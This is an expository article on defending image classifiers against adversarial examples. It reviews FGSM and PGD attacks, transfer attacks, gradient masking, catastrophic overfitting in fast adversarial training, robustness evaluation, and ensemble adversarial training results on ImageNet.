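# Ensemble adversarial training and spectral normalisation as defences against unseen attacks

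## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and the meanings of "unseen"

Ensemble adversarial training and spectral normalisation are two methods for making a neural network harder to fool. Researchers have studied both mostly on image classifiers, which use a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible label and output the label with the highest score. Ensemble adversarial training changes the data the network learns from. Spectral normalisation changes the network by limiting how much a small change in a layer's input can change its output. Attackers can try attacks that weren't available to the developer, so the value of either method depends on how well it protects against attacks not used in training.

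An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave what became the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph that the network GoogLeNet had correctly labelled as a panda, and it then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

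A norm measures how slight a change to an image is by turning the whole list of pixel changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 lets every pixel change by up to 0.02. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker make one large change or many small ones. The budget, written ε, is the largest norm an attack may reach. With pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white, common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, researchers have used 4/255 and 16/256.

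### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using only a weighted sum. Consider a classifier for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with one weight for each of the 10,000 pixels, either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose a picture of a cat scores +1.5.

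An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white, darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (This example ignores pixels that are already pure black or white.) Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the label flips to "dog".

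In general the score shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. On a picture of 100 pixels the same attack would move the score by only 0.02 and achieve nothing. The direction of the changes matters just as much. If the attacker chose each sign by coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about ε·m·√n, here 0.02 again, a hundredth of the shift from the aimed attack. This is why a classifier can withstand camera noise and still fail against an aimed change of the same size.

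Real linear classifiers behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The same attack raised the error rate of a deeper MNIST network to 89.4%.

### Adversarial training and the attacks it relies on

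The obvious remedy is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, which is large when the model does badly, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that gives the largest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's task of choosing parameters that keep the average loss low even under these worst changes.

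If training could solve the inner problem exactly and push the average loss close to zero, almost no change within the budget would fool the model on that data, whichever attack produced it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate the maximum. The protection therefore depends on how good the approximation is, and a model can even learn to make it poor, which is known as gradient masking.

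Three attacks recur throughout the literature. All of them use the gradient ∇ₓL, which records for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

On a linear classifier this is exactly the attack worked out above, and no ℓ∞ attack can beat it. On a deep network it is an approximation that treats the loss as a straight slope over the whole budget. The least-likely-class variant, Step-LL, looks up the label to which the model gives its lowest score, y_LL, and moves towards it:

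x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

FGSM and Step-LL are single-step attacks, since each needs one gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard multi-step attack. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD follows a curved loss much better than one long step, but it requires one gradient computation per step for every training image in every epoch.

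### What the attacker knows

All three formulas need the model's gradient, which an attacker may not have. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method of that name, distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and can run any attack on it directly. A transfer attacker knows the target's architecture and how it was trained, but not its parameters. They train a separate source model, compute adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the target without testing any inputs on the target first. A query attacker can also send inputs to the target and observe its outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

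The common label "black-box" covers both transfer and query attacks. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the target's outputs. That definition includes query attacks but excludes pure transfer attacks. A defence that does well against "black-box attacks" may therefore have been tested against either kind.

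The linear picture partly explains why attacks transfer. Suppose a second cat-and-dog classifier has weights of the same size as the first, agrees with it on the sign of 90% of them, and also gives the picture a score of +1.5. The perturbation crafted on the first classifier pushes the second the right way on 9,000 pixels and the wrong way on 1,000, which lowers the score by 1.6 and flips the label. At 85% agreement the score falls by only 1.4, and the attack just fails. A perturbation can therefore transfer if it points broadly the same way as one crafted on the target and is somewhat larger than a perfectly matched one would need to be. Models trained on the same task tend to end up with similar weights, which makes this broad alignment more likely.

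Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explains transfer by computing adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and a nearly linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the other classifier, which was of a quite different, non-linear type. The researchers claimed only that linearity accounts for a significant proportion of transfer, which seems about right.

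Transfer attacks also have limits. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and then attacked it with seven-step PGD from three sources. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unchanged images, 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the source was an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the source was a copy trained on ordinary images. A defender who tested this network only with perturbations from an undefended model would have concluded that attacks barely reduce its accuracy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded more generally, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower.

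### Five meanings of "unseen"

An attack can be absent from training in several ways. The attacker may compute it on a new source model, use a new algorithm, use a larger budget, change the input in a different way (or measure the change in a different norm), or design the attack around the defence. Papers often claim robustness to "unseen attacks" after testing only one of these, but robustness to one carries over to the others much less than one might hope.

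In their 2017 paper, Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that an earlier team had trained against Step-LL with a budget of 16/256. The network misclassified 26.6% of images when they computed Step-LL on the network itself, as in training, and between 35% and 36% when they computed it on other networks with the same budget. The network's robustness to the training attack therefore did not carry over to attacks computed without access to it.

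The robustness had also failed to carry over to a new algorithm. The same team used half the budget for a random step and then applied Step-LL with the other half, again using the network's own gradients. The error jumped to 64.8%, although the total budget was unchanged and the attack still needed only one gradient computation.

Unseen budgets differ in that accuracy can fall abruptly once an attack exceeds the budget used in training. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, trained with ε = 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack at that budget, but its accuracy dropped steeply just beyond it. Some failure is unavoidable at larger budgets, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

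A different kind of change defeated the same MNIST model within its budget. The 2017 paper *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes rotating each digit by 20 degrees and then applying multi-step FGSM. Rotation alone caused under 5% error, but the combination cut accuracy to 65%, and flipping five random pixels as well brought it below 50%. Robustness does sometimes carry over to other kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues found that this model, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, also kept good accuracy against fairly large ℓ2 changes, though they tested this only with PGD.

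The hardest attacker to defend against is one who has studied the defence. Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence called k-winners-take-all, in which each layer passes on its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the outputs change abruptly, so the gradient at any one point is almost useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, and its inventors' tests included transfer attacks from an independently trained copy. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues guessed that averaging would smooth the jagged loss. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input at every step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

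All five differ from the problem of new test inputs. A model can resist an attack on its training images and fail against the same attack on new ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures this as the robust generalisation gap, which is accuracy under a given attack on the training set minus accuracy under that attack on the test set. Here the images change while the attack stays fixed, whereas with an unseen attack the attack changes while the images stay fixed. More data helps with new images but not necessarily with new attacks. In the error bound that the 2017 paper derives for ensemble adversarial training, some terms shrink as the number of training examples grows, but the term for how much the future attack differs from the training attacks does not.

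### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and the image counts as correct in both cases. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how well the model would do against a perfect attacker. Attacking the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 20 steps of PGD instead of 7 lowered its robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

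Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. It is the share of test inputs that the model provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For the linear classifier, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can move the score by at most 100·ε, so a picture that scores +1.5 is safe from every change smaller than 0.015. For deep networks, such proofs need a bound on how fast the scores can change, which a Lipschitz constant provides. One MNIST model has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a robust accuracy of 93.96% under a strong set of attacks, so the true figure lies between the two. The gap is far wider for most models.

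A certificate holds whatever source model or algorithm the attack uses, so it is the only real answer to attacks nobody has invented yet. It does not cover larger budgets or other kinds of change. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that attackers have targeted certified defences too. If the proof is sound, these attacks can succeed only outside the budget it covers.

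Without a certificate, the best available evidence is that strong attacks have failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard suite, AutoAttack, so that results would not depend on how hard a defence's own inventors had tried to break it. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

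- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, halving it when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm aimed at specific wrong labels, with a loss that does not change when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant (very large scores can otherwise round the gradient to zero);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search on the scores and no gradients at all.

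The variety of attacks matters. One CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack in the list and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 defended models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) objects that such rankings test each model at a single, arbitrary budget and in selected norms, although robustness varies with the budget. This matters for unseen attacks because a model's score at its training budget does not show whether its robustness collapses at a slightly larger one.

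A fixed suite also cannot stand in for an attacker who studies the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and restricted only by the stated rules on what an attacker may do. Most inventors of defences now attempt one, but often not well. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The k-winners-take-all defence shows how much difference an adaptive attack can make. Croce and Hein tested a version with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%, and the full suite cut it to 18.50%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed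 for this defence left 0.16%, though the two teams may not have attacked the same network.

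## How a model learns to weaken its own training attack

A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can learn to classify them correctly only because the perturbations have become nearly harmless. Other attacks still find harmful perturbations within the same size limit. Tramèr and colleagues explained in 2017 how this happens and designed ensemble adversarial training to prevent it.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

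Single-step adversarial training replaces the worst change within the budget with the change that FGSM produces. The trainer's problem becomes

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ]

In this formula, the parameters θ determine both which perturbed image the attack produces, through the gradient, and how the network classifies that image, through the outer L. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, which it can do either by making the network withstand the attack or by making the attack weaker.

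Suppose, for example, that FGSM attacks a single pixel with a budget of 0.1. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the loss to 5, while darkening it by 0.1 leaves the loss at 0.1. The loss slopes upwards towards the bright side, so FGSM brightens the pixel and the training loss is 5. Training can lower the loss on the brightened image, which makes the network robust. But it can also bend the loss curve in a tiny region around the original image, so that the slope at that point reverses. FGSM then darkens the pixel, and the training loss is 0.1. The brightened image still has a loss of 5, but training no longer penalises this because FGSM no longer produces that image.

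Tramèr and colleagues argued that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the training problem has both a robust global minimum and one they called degenerate. In the robust solution, the loss under FGSM and the worst loss within the perturbation budget are both near zero. In the degenerate solution, the loss under FGSM is still near zero, but the worst loss is far higher. They compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designer intended. It is also a case of gradient masking, since following the gradient fails to find adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

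### The evidence from ImageNet

The adversarially trained Inception v3 fits this description. It withstood its own Step-LL attack much better than it did perturbations from other networks or Step-LL after a random step. The training looked very successful when judged by the model's own attack alone, with an error of 26.6% compared with 69.6% for an undefended Inception v3.

To measure how much the attack had weakened, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from Step-LL on 1,000 test images with the loss from a multi-step attack, which stood in for the true maximum. They called the result the approximation ratio. Step-LL reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on the undefended network and only 7% on the adversarially trained network.

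The paper confusingly describes Step-LL as getting "within 19% of the optimum loss", which would make an attack at 7% stronger than one at 19%. The MNIST results in the same paper show that the figures are ratios of the attack's loss to the maximum, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. Adversarial training took the ratio from 17% to 0% for one network and from 25% to 0% for another, and the researchers describe this as a decline in the quality of the attack. If the figures were distances from the maximum, 0% would mean a perfect attack. An attack with a ratio of 19% can still be worth training on, because the loss has no upper limit and the attack needs only enough of it to change the label.

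The directions of the perturbations were further evidence of this. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, single-step and multi-step attacks would push the pixels the same way. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the undefended network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was longer after adversarial training, 0.17 against 0.10, so the drop was not caused by the loss becoming flatter around each image. The loss was steep near the images, but the gradient there was a poor predictor of how the loss changed across the rest of the budget.

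Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 19.6% of unchanged images, 38.0% of images with Step-LL perturbations from the undefended Inception v3, and 30.8% of those with perturbations from the adversarially trained version. Because the Inception ResNet v2 had not been trained to resist such perturbations, its lower error on the last set indicates that the attack itself had become weaker.

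### Escaping the bend with a random step

If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker can avoid it by computing the gradient somewhere else. The randomised single-step attack R+FGSM does this in two moves:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

R+Step-LL is the same attack aimed at the least likely label. When α is half the budget ε, a pixel changes by the full ε if its random step and gradient step go in the same direction, and returns to its starting value if they go in opposite directions. The attack therefore leaves about half the pixels unchanged, but it still more than doubled the Inception network's error.

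Tramèr and colleagues then compared the attack with a random first step to a two-step version of Step-LL, which computes the gradient twice. The two-step attack was stronger on the undefended network, as expected, with an error of 86.3% against 80.0%, but weaker on the adversarially trained network, at 58.3% against 64.8%. A random first step was thus more useful against the adversarially trained network than a first step along that network's own gradient.

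The random step mainly helps an attacker who has the target's parameters. The adversarially trained network had an error of 31.4% on R+Step-LL perturbations from an undefended Inception v4, compared with 36.3% on plain Step-LL perturbations. But a query attacker who sees the target's scores could also use R+Step-LL by estimating the gradient after the random step.

An obvious response is to train on the randomised attack, R+FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, training a small network for 100 epochs. It reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. The random step changed which attack the network could weaken, but training still rewarded the network for weakening it.

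That 18.0% came from one network, and the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated the experiment with ten seeds and got an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. When they drew the starting point uniformly from the whole budget, instead of moving every pixel by exactly half of it, the average rose to 72.92%. Doubling the gradient step as well raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The larger step on its own did not help (26.53%).

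### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that the uniform random start also worked on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Adding the random start gave 44.01%, and lengthening the gradient step to 10/255 gave 46.06%. Training on seven-step PGD reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. They could verify the small MNIST networks' robustness exactly at a budget of 0.1, rather than only test it with attacks. The FGSM-trained network had a verified accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 96.7% after PGD training, so training on a single-step attack can reach the robust solution.

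They named the failure in the unsuccessful runs catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured what they called gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it:

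E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear throughout the perturbation budget, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. During catastrophic overfitting, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations also fell, as Tramèr and colleagues had found in the ImageNet network. Catastrophic overfitting appears to be the degenerate solution developing suddenly partway through training.

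Whether training collapses depends heavily on the size of the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. The budget for the Inception network was larger, at about 16/255. Adding attack steps does not always prevent collapse, since on CIFAR-10 training on two-step PGD also collapsed once the budget was large enough.

### Why the random start helps, and where it stops helping

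Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε in one direction or the other, so a network might become robust to those changes but not to smaller ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations after moving every pixel's change to +ε or −ε, which removes the intermediate values. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety evidently did not explain why the random start helped.

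Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a uniform start and a gradient step of size α, the expected ℓ2 length of the perturbation over d pixels is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this length is about 7/255 per pixel instead of 8/255. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error in that approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled, so a shorter perturbation has less error. The formula also helps explain one of the failures that Wong and colleagues reported. At α = 16/255, twice the budget, the length returns to the full 8/255 per pixel, and training with that step size ended at 0.00% robust accuracy.

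If the perturbation's length is what matters, the random start should be unnecessary, and the results supported this. FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start. Both runs stopped training early if a collapse began. The random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255 but did not remove the problem, since robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255.

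### What causes the collapse

Researchers agree on what a collapsed network looks like, but not on why training produces one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closest to explaining it, using a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, each of which detects a small pattern anywhere in the image. During training, one filter became a noise-amplifying edge detector. Faint random noise then switched many of the network's units on or off, and the gradient changed completely. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused the collapse.

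More recent work has looked for signs inside larger networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, which lower the loss although the attack is supposed to raise it, as in the one-pixel example. A few appear before the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had used for more than one class. This may well be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

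Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a chosen label. They argue that the FGSM perturbations of a collapsed network contain a pattern typical of the correct class, and that the network predicts the label from that pattern. This would explain why one of their networks scored 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that penalises perturbations that resemble the average perturbation for their class. The collapse did not happen, and accuracy under 50-step PGD was 21.00% at the end of training. This result supports their account, but many other changes to the training loss also prevent the collapse.

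*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the 2017 argument. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness.

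This is roughly what one would expect if the robust and degenerate solutions have about the same training loss, so that nothing in the loss pulls the weights back once they have drifted. The result needs some caution, however, because Pan trained with label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct label. That keeps the loss well above zero, so changes in it look small as percentages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double during a collapse, which suggests that the degenerate solution can have a considerably lower training loss. If so, the loss would pull the weights towards that solution rather than let them drift there.

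Pan also found a warning sign in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, when the cosine similarity between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Weak tests miss the collapse. Under PGD with three small steps, the network's measured accuracy rose to 86% as its real robustness disappeared.

### Remedies without outside models

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this fault by computing some of the perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network cannot influence. Many later remedies need only the network itself. The simplest is to stop training when the collapse begins. Wong and colleagues checked a single batch with five-step PGD after each epoch and recovered 38.86% robust accuracy from a run that would have ended at zero. Accuracy on unchanged images was lower, at 71.14% instead of 85.18%.

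In the MNIST experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, blanking random pixels during training also reduced masking. One FGSM-trained network had an error of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM, a clear sign of masking. With random blanking, the errors were 11.6% and 11.1%. The benefit was slight for other network designs, and they did not use the technique on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it substantially reduces accuracy there.

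GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, directly penalises curvature in the loss around an image by adding one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the network's output scores instead of its gradients took half the time and worked better. They report that adding noise to the image without any alignment is also effective.

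*SORA* (2026) sorts the many other remedies into those that add randomness, penalise some property of the network, adapt the step size, or choose a better starting point. Researchers usually tested these methods under different conditions, so their results were hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network designs and settings and no extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs. For each method, they kept the version of the network that performed best under PGD on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero.

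| Training method | What it changes | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | nothing | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | random start from a range wider than the budget | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | penalty on gradients that change direction | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| LIET | removes label information during training | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
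| NuAT | penalty on differences between the scores for clean and perturbed images | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | multi-step attack | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |

The best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training with averaged weights (last row) in less than half the time. This is the fairer comparison, because the single-step methods also used averaged weights. Pan and Yao say that some single-step methods match or surpass PGD training, and this is true by a wide margin when PGD training doesn't use averaged weights (44.33%).

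Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, NuAT fell to 14.41%, while LIET reached 26.64% and PGD with averaged weights 26.90%. A method that penalises abnormal adversarial examples averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run probably collapsed. LIET stayed robust on all three datasets. Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, but the results for the other methods come from public code.

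Pan's remedy, which follows from his account of the cause, is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. He added the reset to a training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. However, Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, one run reset an epoch later, when the average itself had deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

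Another remedy trains the network on perturbations computed from earlier versions of itself, instead of from separate models. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, attacked adversarially trained networks with FGSM perturbations computed on versions saved earlier in the same training run. The finished networks did worst against the early versions, whose gradients still gave strong perturbations. They therefore saved a copy each time the training loss fell by 0.2, until it dropped below 0.5, and trained on perturbations from these copies as well as from the current network. This largely removed the weakness to early versions, without the need to train other models first. However, they tested this with FGSM, and a network can do well under FGSM and still have no robustness to PGD.

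## Ensemble adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training fails because the network being trained also supplies the gradient for the attack it trains on. In ensemble adversarial training, most of the perturbations come from other networks, whose parameters stay fixed. Tramèr and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 as a defence against transfer attacks. They acknowledged that robustness to white-box attacks would be more valuable, but considered it much harder to achieve for a deployed model.

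### The procedure

The trainer needs a few networks that have already learned the task from ordinary images. For every batch of training images, the trainer then

1. picks a source model at random from these fixed networks and the current version of the network in training;
2. computes Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the images in the batch, and replaces those images with the perturbed versions;
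3. updates the network in training on the whole batch with the correct labels, and leaves the fixed networks as they are.

The loss on a perturbed image is

L(θ, x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(φ, x, y_LL)), y)

Here φ stands for the parameters of the source, which also determines the least likely label y_LL. When the source is a fixed network, changing θ does not affect the perturbed image, so training can lower this loss only by making the trained network classify that image correctly. When the source is the trained network itself, φ equals θ and training can also lower the loss by weakening the attack. In the ImageNet experiments, the trained network was the source in only a third or a quarter of the batches.

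The method also needs the perturbations to transfer. A perturbation from a fixed network is a useful approximation of the worst perturbation within the budget only if it also raises the loss of the network being trained. It may do so early in training but not later, because the fixed networks do not change as the trained network learns to withstand their perturbations.

A fixed network always gives the same perturbation for the same image, so a trainer could compute these perturbations for the whole training set once, before training. With n − 1 fixed networks, only one batch in n would then need an extra gradient computation, so each batch would take less computation on average than in ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, and to make room they used batches of 16 images on each of their 50 machines, compared with 32 in the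 earlier Inception v3 training. Training also took longer to converge, which they attributed to the smaller batches and the harder adversarial examples. Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, up from 187 with single-step adversarial training, and Inception ResNet v2 needed 175, up from about 160.

Vivek and colleagues object that someone has to train the fixed networks first, so the total computation grows in proportion to their number. This is a fair objection for a new dataset, but it matters less on ImageNet, where trained networks were already publicly available.

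### What "ensemble" does not mean here

The fixed networks are used only during training, so the finished defence is a single network. An ensemble defence, by contrast, runs several networks on every test input and combines their outputs. Transfer weakens the usual argument for ensemble defences, repeated in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), that an attacker must fool most of the networks instead of one. The same paper cites a 2020 experiment in which adversarial texts crafted for one classifier fooled it every time and fooled classifiers of two other designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. A majority vote of the three would have been wrong on at least 90% of the texts.

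An ensemble attack computes one perturbation that fools several source models at once, in the hope that it will fool other models too. Ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, takes each perturbation from a single source. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) proposes a stronger ensemble attack and includes ensemble adversarial training in its list of defences.

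### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks in this way and attacked them with adversarial examples made on three held-out models (Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2). They ran five algorithms (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, multi-step FGSM and PGD) on each held-out model and on all three together, giving 20 transferred attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256. The last column of the table gives the error under the most damaging of the 20, measured on 10,000 test images.

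| Network and training | Fixed source models | Error on unchanged images | Error under white-box Step-LL | Error under worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | none | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | the same two plus Inception ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
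| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | none | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training makes both designs much more robust to transferred attacks. After single-step training, the worst transferred attack raised Inception v3's error 18.8 points above its error on unchanged images. After ensemble training with two fixed sources, the increase was 10.4 points. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 14.7 points to 6.8. Ensemble training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2.

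These attacks were unseen because they came from new source models and mostly used algorithms absent from training. The budget and the norm stayed the same, and nobody had designed the attacks against this defence. The held-out models were also undefended networks trained on the same images as the target, and some were closely related to the training sources. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the two Inception v3 networks from an Inception ResNet v2, with similar results, and found that perturbations from the network with three fixed sources did not seriously harm the one with two.

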